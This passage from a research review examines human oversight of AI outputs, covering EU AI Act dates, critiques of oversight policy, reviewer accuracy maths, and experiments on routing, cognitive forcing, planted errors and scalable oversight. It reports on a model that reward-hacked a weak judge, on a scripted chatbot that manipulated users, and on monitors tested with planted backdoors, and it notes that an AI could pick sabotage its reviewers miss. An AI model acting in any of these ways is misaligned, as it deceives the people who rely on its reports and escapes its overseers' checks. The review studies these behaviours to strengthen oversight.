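The delay in producing standards is one reason why lawmakers postponed the obligations. Another is that national authorities were late in setting up the bodies and procedures for enforcing them. Besides the December 2027 start for Annex III uses, such as recruitment and assessing creditworthiness, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two later dates:

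- **2 August 2028:** Article 14 begins to apply to AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.
- **2 August 2030:** providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply even if the system was already in use before the rules began to apply.

Most other systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply become subject to the obligations only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool bought in early 2027 without Article 14 ever applying to it, as long as the tool's design did not change significantly.

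### Green's objection to oversight rules

When Article 14 was still a proposal, Green (2021) argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green found little evidence to support any of these approaches. Adding a token reviewer is enough to avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions. People with real discretion often override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. None of the policies defined meaningful oversight precisely enough to test.

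His second objection is that ineffective oversight makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. A government agency can adopt a tool because it is supposed to be more accurate than its staff, then answer complaints about errors by pointing out that the same staff check its results. This also lets the agency shift blame to front-line workers. Green thinks officials who trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrule it should improve it or stop using it.

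One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when deciding sentences. COMPAS is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, someone needs to show that judges can tell when it is wrong.

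Green also criticizes guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight. The break-even condition supports this criticism. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overrides 1% of its outputs. To meet an expected override rate of 5%, reviewers would have to override at least 40 correct outputs in every 1,000.

He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Regulators should presume that human oversight doesn't work "unless proven otherwise", and an agency that wants to rely on it should have to supply the evidence. The agency would first justify using an algorithm at all, considering how trustworthy it is and how much the decision calls for human discretion. It would then test how people use the algorithm, first with lay people in a laboratory and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would review the results before approving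 the system, and the agency would monitor it afterwards.

In the terms used here, the agency would have to measure q0 and q1 before relying on them. This requirement seems right, because both can be measured and the benefits of review are too uncertain to assume. But much of Green's evidence concerns average performance, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still prevent enough catastrophic errors to be worthwhile. An agency should be able to meet the burden of proof by showing that its reviewers catch severe errors, even if they add some minor ones.

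The presumption also shouldn't be an excuse to remove reviewers and let the AI run alone, a conclusion Green himself rejects. Where the evidence is missing, he would usually have people make the decision without the algorithm. That default is harder to use for an AI agent that works faster than any person could. The realistic alternative may then be to limit what the agent can do or not to deploy it. A developer who wants to deploy it should have to show that it is safe enough.

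Later EU policy partly addresses the criticism that a human reviewer makes a risky system look safe. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, so a company can't escape the Act's other requirements by adding a person who approves the results. But no rule on oversight addresses Green's point that some uses of AI would be unjust even if every output were correct. He gives police facial recognition as an example, and a reviewer who corrected all its mistakes would only make it more effective.

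### When a flawed check beats none

The obvious reply to Green is that catching some errors is better than catching none. The framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) supports this reply because it treats human oversight as one layer of a wider safety system, which also includes management, organizations, regulators and government. If several layers each stop some errors, no single layer has to stop them all.

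The reply holds if the check passes the break-even condition and the other safeguards stay as strong as before. Suppose automated tests and access controls stop 80% of harmful outputs, so 20% get through. Adding a reviewer who catches 30% of the remainder reduces that to 14%. But if the developer relaxes the tests and controls because a person is now checking, and they stop only 70%, then 21% get through, slightly more than with no reviewer.

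In general, let *s* be the share of harmful outputs that the other safeguards stop without a reviewer, and *s*′ the share they stop once a reviewer is in place. Adding the reviewer reduces the harmful outputs that get through only if:

(1 − *s*′) × (1 − q0) < 1 − *s*

A reviewer who catches 30% of errors can make up for only a modest weakening of the other safeguards, from stopping 80% of errors to stopping about 71%. The same reasoning applies to the decision to deploy. If a company releases a dangerous system only because a person checks its outputs, and that person catches 30% of its errors, the check has led to the 70% that get through.

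How often people relax in this way is uncertain, but Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI once someone is looking over it.

A flawed check is therefore easiest to justify when a false alarm only causes a short delay, a missed error would be very harmful, and the organization would have used the same system and other safeguards without the check. The case for it is weakest when it is the reason for approving a system that nobody would otherwise trust.

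### Spending a limited amount of review

So far the reviewer has checked everything. If they can check only some outputs, they should begin with those most likely to be wrong. For a single output with a probability *p* of being wrong, review pays, again leaving aside time, if:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > (1 − q1) / (*c* × q0)

For the reviewer in the example, this means checking outputs that have more than about a 9% chance of being wrong, if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If a missed error is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1%.

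Checking fewer outputs can improve the result. Suppose a 90% accurate AI produces 1,000 outputs, and a good warning signal picks out 300 that contain 75 of the 100 errors. A reviewer who checks only those 300 fixes about 23 errors and creates about 7, a net gain of 16. Checking all 1,000 would give a net gain of 3, because most of the extra checks would be on answers that were already right. Such a signal is hard to find because an AI's confidence often fails to reveal its errors. The reviewer may also be less reliable on the selected cases if they are harder.

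Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this idea into a test for companies that want to deploy AI agents. READY, a framework developed at the company Scale AI, treats human review as a cost and looks for the cheapest arrangement that reaches a chosen level of reliability. Its simplest version is routing by a threshold on a signal such as the agent's stated confidence. If *k* is the share accepted without review, *r* the agent's success rate on that share, and *h* the success rate on the cases people review, then:

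reliability = (*k* × *r*) + (1 − *k*) × *h*

A company chooses the threshold on one set of cases, fixes it, and tests it on another set. The system passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its performance, not just the average, reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tested this on 16 AI systems and 750 medical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent searched a patient's records to decide whether a kidney injury had developed within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. But to qualify at 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review because one gives better warning of its errors.

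The result depends on how good the reviewers are, which a company using the framework can assume instead of measuring. To make that assumption visible, READY calculates the minimum reviewer performance the system needs to qualify. Suppose an agent is right 72.5% of the time overall, and the system accepts 70% of its work, of which 80% is right. To reach 76% reliability, the reviewers must resolve about 67% of the remaining cases correctly, before allowing for statistical uncertainty. The agent is right on only 55% of those cases, so reviewers who approved everything would be about 12 percentage points below the requirement.

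This is close to the evidence Green wants from government agencies, as long as someone then checks that the reviewers meet the requirement. READY also allows a separate limit on severe failures, such as a maximum probability of a specified disaster. Without that limit, a catastrophic failure counts the same as a minor one toward the reliability target.

### What happened when output doubled

Many organizations receive more outputs than their staff can read, and don't choose so carefully which ones to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 a month, up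 from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

Reviewing did not keep pace. The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewed by at least one person** | 89% | 68% |
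| **Received a written comment from a human reviewer** | 39% | 21% |
| **Reviewed by an AI tool** | 19% | 84% |

These percentages hide two changes. People commented on more pull requests in total than before because there were so many more of them, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

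Open-source projects show some of the same pressure. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organizations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. Weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so it may partly reflect who uses AI. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

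At the company He and colleagues studied, the thinner review caused no visible rise in bad code. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost reviews may have been catching little, as the break-even condition would predict if the code was already good. The automated reviewers may also have caught many errors people used to find.

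The data can't distinguish these explanations from the possibility that problems went unnoticed. He and colleagues warn that counting reversals misses defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the extra fixes addressed old problems or new ones. Most importantly, developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem with it, so an undiscovered security hole doesn't affect the reversal rate, whether or not a person reviewed the code.

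## Which designs help people catch more errors?

In the best result so far, people checked only the cases where the AI's confidence was low, and they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. The other designs help less or have weaker evidence. Making people think before they accept an AI's answer helps them catch some of the errors they would otherwise miss. Planting known errors among the real cases makes people better at finding errors of the same kind. Researchers have tested few of these designs on the output of current AI systems.

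### Sending people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated the accuracy of every sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the correct answer.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for the task. For each sentence, it listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted runs and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict, which ranged from 0.5 to 1 because there were two possible verdicts.

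The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 paid raters, working without its help, were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was more accurate than the AI (71.3% versus 60.5%). Using the human answer for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, higher than either alone.

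The size of the gain depends on how many cases go to people and how much better they are on those cases:

(280 / 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points

The rule worked because the AI's errors were concentrated where its confidence was low. About 111 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were in those 280 sentences, so people saw 47% of the errors by checking 15% of the sentences. The other 125 or so errors were in sentences that the rule never sent to anyone.

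### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They divided raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the results for individual raters on the 280 sentences:

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
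|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| **Search results and quoted evidence** | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| **Evidence, reasoning and verdicts** | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. The quoted evidence helped when the AI was right, did no detectable harm when it was wrong, and was the only kind of help that significantly raised average accuracy. Search results alone made no clear difference, and a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance.

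The evidence may have been safer because it could be sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, with links, so a rater could read one and reach a different conclusion from the AI without realizing it. Warnings did not have the same effect, since some groups over-relied on the AI even though every group with help had read that it could be misleading.

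*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Without an AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups became more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

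Jain and colleagues combined evidence with majority voting by collecting more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

The improvement took a lot of work. Raters with evidence completed about 15 ratings an hour, and each sentence needed about five for a majority vote, so the 280 sentences would take roughly 100 hours. That would produce about 70 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone, or around an hour and a half of work per additional correct verdict. Every form of help slowed raters, and search results alone slowed them most.

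Paying for accuracy did not solve over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% right. Among raters working without AI help, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% for those who weren't. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them with or without the bonus. In the maze experiments, by contrast, higher pay made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions.

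### When the raters got better

The most useful kind of help changed as the raters gained experience. In a later wave drawn from the same pool, unassisted raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. They had practised on this task and on similar ones for other teams, but the score may also have risen because weaker raters were less likely to return.

Quoted evidence no longer improved these raters' accuracy. Routing still worked, and the combined system reached 90.3% with majority votes from unassisted raters and 90.5% with votes from raters who saw the evidence. On the uncertain sentences, raters without help scored 74.1%, while those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%. An organization that tests its interface on new reviewers could therefore choose one that makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

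The reported gain from routing is probably somewhat too high, because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.62 for being among the best on the same sentences they used to report the result. A range of cut-offs below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with fresh ratings in the later wave. But the sentences and the AI's confidence scores were the same each time, so nobody has shown that this cut-off works on new sentences.

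### Why it worked for fact-checking

Routing worked here but did little in the studies of AI behaviour. Choosing the cut-off with hindsight cannot explain the difference, because Xu and colleagues also calculated the best cut-off with hindsight, and it would have added only 0.6 points.

The AI's confidence was much more useful in the fact-checking study, where its accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. On the deception transcripts, no measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence was much better than chance at predicting whether the model was right.

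People were also better at this task. An individual rater without help was right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences the AI got wrong, while groups of people in the studies of AI behaviour were right on only 29% and 37% of the AI's errors. Part of this gap comes from the format, because guessing between "accurate" and "inaccurate" is right half the time, and many questions in the other studies had more options. But an ordinary person with a search engine can also check facts, and can't answer most expert-level academic questions.

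Finally, people had evidence they could check quickly. A quotation from a reliable page can settle whether phosphorus fertilizes algae, but a reviewer can't look up online whether an agent is secretly sabotaging its task. The nearest equivalent might be to show the reviewer the relevant lines of the agent's transcript without a verdict. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested this.

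These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied the three features one at a time. The AI was also older and made more errors than a current system would. If a newer model mainly avoids the errors on low-confidence sentences, people will have little left to correct, even if its confidence scores remain accurate.

### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision so that the person has to think about it. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice:

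- **Judging first:** people chose an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Waiting:** the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Asking:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The 199 participants were shown pictures of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made a suggestion and explained it, but a quarter of the time it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

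When the AI was wrong, 49% of people working without it picked the right ingredient. Only 8% did when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing. Cognitive forcing therefore reversed nearly half of the drop caused by ordinary AI help, but people still did much worse than those who never saw the AI's suggestion.

Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Accuracy where the AI was wrong (q0) rose by 19 points. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that accuracy where it was right (q1) fell from about 72% to 67%. This trade-off is good if the reviewer's job is to catch serious errors, but with a more accurate AI the fall in q1 would affect many more cases.

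The three versions did not differ significantly, so the benefit may come from any pause for thought rather than from committing to an answer. Waiting takes less work than judging first, which requires the reviewer to do the whole task, but even a 30-second wait would add 100 minutes to a day with 200 reviews. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they caught more of its errors. A company that chooses its review tool by staff preference may therefore choose one that leads staff to catch fewer errors.

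Another advantage of judging first is that it produces a record. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that build and test software, recommends that reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, and that organizations track how often the two disagree. Once the correct answers are known, the record would also show how often reviewers gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation.

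A pause is less promising against errors that are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to reduce the effect and reports that making people wait before responding did not eliminate it. In the face-matching experiment, judging first did not fully protect people either, because even their unaided judgements drifted towards "match".

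A well-timed warning may work as well alone as with a required written response. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which followed a script and sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by steering them towards a lower-rated hotel. A second AI monitored the conversation. People followed the manipulative recommendations 71.7% of the time without warnings, and 53.7% of the time when they were warned at the moment of manipulation. Requiring them to write a response as well had no detectable extra benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect, and the monitor behind the warnings could be wrong.

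### Learning when to defer

A confidence cut-off considers only how likely the AI is to be right. *Learned deferral* also takes into account how likely the person is to be right. It uses past cases with known answers to estimate both, then sends a new case to the person if:

*h*(*x*) > *a*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is the person's estimated accuracy on cases like *x*, and *a*(*x*) is the AI's. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of both early and advanced cases of a disease, while doctors are right on 70% of early cases and 95% of advanced ones. A cut-off based on the AI's confidence would treat both kinds of case alike, whereas learned deferral would send only the advanced cases to doctors.

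The best-known tests come from medicine, because hospitals have records of AI scores, doctors' opinions and eventual diagnoses. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, uses a diagnostic AI's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the AI or a clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring (fibrosis). Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the AI was better at early fibrosis. The combined system left radiologists with 73.7% to 92.0% fewer cases to assess. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by stage, it scored 0.92 on the developers' test set and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external ones.

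This routing design saves time, but someone first has to collect enough cases with human answers, AI answers and correct answers. Such cases are easier to collect for scans with a fixed set of diagnoses than for an agent that can fail in many different ways. Shi and colleagues fitted routing rules to the output of much newer general-purpose models, and one of the rules always kept the AI's answer.

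The estimates also go out of date. In the fact-checking study, individual raters' unassisted accuracy on the uncertain sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1% between waves, so a rule fitted to the first wave would have sent too few cases to raters in the second. If a better model replaced the AI, the old rule would send too many cases to people.

### Dividing the work

A designer can give the person and the AI different parts of a question instead of having both answer all of it. In the successful fact-checking system, the AI searched for evidence and the rater judged it. The meta-analyses also suggest that teams do better when people and AI have separate parts of a task, though only a few experiments have tested this.

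The division of the task has to leave the person to answer the question that matters, and GPT-5-mini's subtasks for the deception transcripts did not do this. It might be safer for a person to decide in advance what must be true for the output to be acceptable, then use the AI to gather evidence on each point.

An experiment with 36 people overseeing coding agents suggests why such a list could help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which discusses the experiment, attributes the defects participants missed to their reliance on generic checks. They did not look for evidence that would have exposed a particular fault. For example, a program can run without an error message and still calculate the wrong total. Checking the total on a case with a known answer would reveal the fault.

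Developers can also make an agent stop for review after a limited number of steps. The same work cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This keeps each review short, but the survey shows only what companies do, not whether their reviewers catch more errors. More frequent stops could even lead people to miss more errors, if they begin to approve each step automatically.

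### Practice with feedback

Reviewers can only catch errors they know how to recognize, which takes practice. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate. Many objects look very different in an X-ray than in reality. International rules require repeated training as well as an initial course.

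General training in avoiding mental errors has a weaker record. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial in which mental health professionals who learned about common errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. In another study, training medical students in cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their errors. Neither study concerned AI advice, but the 20-hour AI course did not protect physicians from planted mistakes either. Together, these results suggest that practice on realistic cases helps more than lessons about bias.

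People who review a good AI's work can gradually lose the practice they need. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) examines this problem and cites a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. After several centres introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The doctors may have lost skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

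Some industries require people to keep working without automation, or at least to keep practising. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep their licences active. Anyone who falls short must work 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year. Gan and Gan propose similar rules for people who check AI output, with regular tests and a minimum amount of unaided checking. They would base the minimum on how many errors the reviewer must be able to catch, not on a fixed number of hours.

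Their proposal is based on a mathematical model and evidence from other fields. The closest thing to a test of it with generative AI is the fact-checkers' improvement, but Jain and colleagues did not design that study to separate the effect of practice from other causes.

### Planting known errors

An organization can also plant errors and count how many its reviewers find. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. As soon as a screener reports it, the system reveals that it was fake. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and measures their performance. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training.

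Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people detect real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the real images contained one. Adding 50 images with feedback to a block of 250, either all together or spread throughout, helped the students find more of the real targets. Half of the added images contained a T when they appeared together, and all of them did when they were spread throughout. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had not simply begun to report a target more often. An earlier version of the method did increase false alarms, so the low rate may not hold for harder tasks.

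But the benefit was limited to targets like the planted ones. When students searched for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were one letter, they got better at finding only that letter. When 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% were the other, students got better at finding both, but improved more on the common one. Eye tracking helped explain this by showing that students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, and did not examine more shapes in total.

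In a further experiment with 81 students, planted targets helped even when students never learned which ones they had missed. Detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The students seem to have adjusted to how common they believed the target was. Without feedback, however, detection of the letter planted less often did not improve.

The extra images increased the number of cases by 20%, and students in the opening experiment took about 8% longer to decide that an image contained no target. An organization could save time by planting fewer errors, but that would probably reduce the benefit.

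Evidence from real airports is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. The US performance data are secret, so outsiders can't easily check how well the system works or which settings work best. Becker and colleagues also doubt that airports could plant enough examples to cover every kind of threat.

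### Using planted errors to test reviewers

Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more alert, they provide cases with known answers, so an organization can use them to measure q0 and q1 for its own reviewers.

Gan and Gan stress that such a test has to include clean cases and count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of them, but one also rejects 5% of the clean cases and the other rejects 40%. Their sensitivity, *d*′, is very different:

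- 5% false alarms: *d*′ = 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.2
- 40% false alarms: *d*′ = 0.52 + 0.25 = 0.8

The test also has to be large. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 planted errors and 100 clean cases would measure *d*′ only to within about ±0.5. That is precise enough to distinguish these two reviewers, but not to detect a gradual loss of skill from one test to the next.

The result also depends on how the organization mixes the planted errors with real work. If half the cases in a test contain an error, reviewers will probably catch more than they would in a normal week, as the radiologists did when half their mammograms showed cancer. Planting errors at a low rate within the normal workload gives a more realistic figure, but collecting enough of them takes longer.

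In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research propose that leading AI companies run such tests on the oversight of their internal agents. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, throughout the agents' activity and then report the share that got past both its AI monitors and its human reviewers.

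Testing the whole process matters because people see so little of the activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after automatic filtering. If the monitors flag 90% of planted flaws, the filters pass on 80% of those, and the reviewers recognize half of what reaches them, the whole process catches 36% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5). Testing the reviewers alone would give a catch rate of 50%.

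Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to test AI monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Such tests would need more safeguards than the airport version, where the planted weapon is only an image, because a planted backdoor that reviewers approve must never reach a working system. Pistillo and colleagues expect the results to be too optimistic, since people who suspect a test behave differently. A reviewer who finds every planted backdoor may still miss a kind of sabotage that nobody thought to plant, especially if an AI chooses one that its reviewers don't know how to find.

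## What follows for scalable oversight?

Scalable oversight is for tasks that people can't judge well on their own, so it depends heavily on how well they use an AI's help. The experiments so far are mostly discouraging. People who question a capable model about its answers are often no more accurate than the model, because they tend to follow it when it is wrong. Showing people arguments for both possible answers seems to help them reject wrong ones, but few experiments have checked whether this works better than accepting the model's answer.

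In most of the proposed methods, the AI supplies arguments, criticism or evidence, and a person gives the verdict. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. With AI critics, one model lists the faults in another's work and a person then rates the work. Other methods split a task into parts that a person can check, an approach that failed badly on the deception transcripts. If the person can't reject a wrong answer that comes with a good argument, the extra material may only make the model more convincing.

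Developers can use a judge's verdict to decide what to do with a single output, or as feedback to train the model. A judge who always accepts the model's answer may do little harm when developers are deciding about a single output, but is useless for training.

### What a deferential judge teaches

Suppose a judge marks each of a model's answers as right or wrong, and training rewards the ones marked right. A right answer earns the reward with probability q1. A wrong answer earns it with probability 1 − q0, the chance that the judge fails to reject it. The difference between the two is what pushes the model towards right answers:

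q1 − (1 − q0) = q0 + q1 − 1

A judge who accepts every answer accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, so the difference between the two rates is zero. If the model is right 90% of the time, this judge's verdicts are 90% accurate, but they reward mistakes as much as correct answers. For the same model, a judge who accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones is accurate only 77% of the time. But the difference is 0.3, so training on those verdicts would favour right answers.

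A model can also learn a judge's blind spots through training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which used AI judges, the trained model learned a judge's mistakes when they followed a pattern, such as wrongly rejecting a whole type of answer, but not when they were tied to a single answer. Using several judges didn't help when they all shared a blind spot.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. When the judge saw just the model's solution, the model's reward kept rising over a long training run, but its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The model had learned to write solutions that the judge wrongly accepted, which is a form of *reward hacking*.

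The evidence that human raters cause the same problem is weaker, given the doubts about the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

### The sandwiching experiment

Researchers can't easily test oversight of a model that knows more than everyone, because nobody could grade the results. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this that became known as *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts then check the results.

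Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simple version at Anthropic, using known answers instead of the experts. Participants could chat freely with an assistant they knew was unreliable. One group answered exam questions on specialist subjects. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

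On the exam questions, people alone were right 57% of the time, the model at its best 66%, and people with the model 75%. On the stories, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%. Both tasks therefore showed complementarity, with people using only a chat window to work with the model. Participants said it helped to ask for specific facts before an answer, to restart the conversation and ask about each option separately, and to request quotations from the story.

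The experiment was small, with five people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group because those two had scored 84% and 89% without help, far above the model, and so didn't fit the design. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. This probably taught them little, since their accuracy barely changed between the first and second halves of the work.

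A bigger concern is that people couldn't tell when they had been misled. On the exam questions where the group's combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues didn't think the method was reliable enough for high-stakes use.

### When people know less than the model

The sandwiching participants may have done well because they already knew some answers that the model didn't. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) therefore chose subjects that few people know anything about: medicine (including surgery), two areas of law, and Lojban, an artificial language.

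In their first study, 192 participants each answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after chatting with an OpenAI model. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They also received the questioning tips from the sandwiching experiment, but couldn't look anything up elsewhere.

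People alone were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, which was significantly worse than the model's 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

The total doesn't show that participants answered a fair number of questions correctly where the model had failed. Each participant had one question that the model had answered wrongly, 192 in all, and they got 72 of these right, a q0 of about 38%. But their overall score implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies.

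Before chatting with the model, half of the participants also read arguments it had written for each of the two answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate than the other participants on the questions the model had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that last comparison, so the result is promising but should be replicated. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus made no detectable difference.

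The second study gave people better conditions. The 106 participants were freelancers who had already done a trial task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question they gave a first impression, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half the participants also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

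The participants with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Experts later judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, scored 73%. That group was small and not part of the randomized experiment, but its result suggests that GPT-4's answers added little to what people could find for themselves. If the people's errors and GPT-4's had been independent, an oracle choosing the better of their answers would have scored about 93%.

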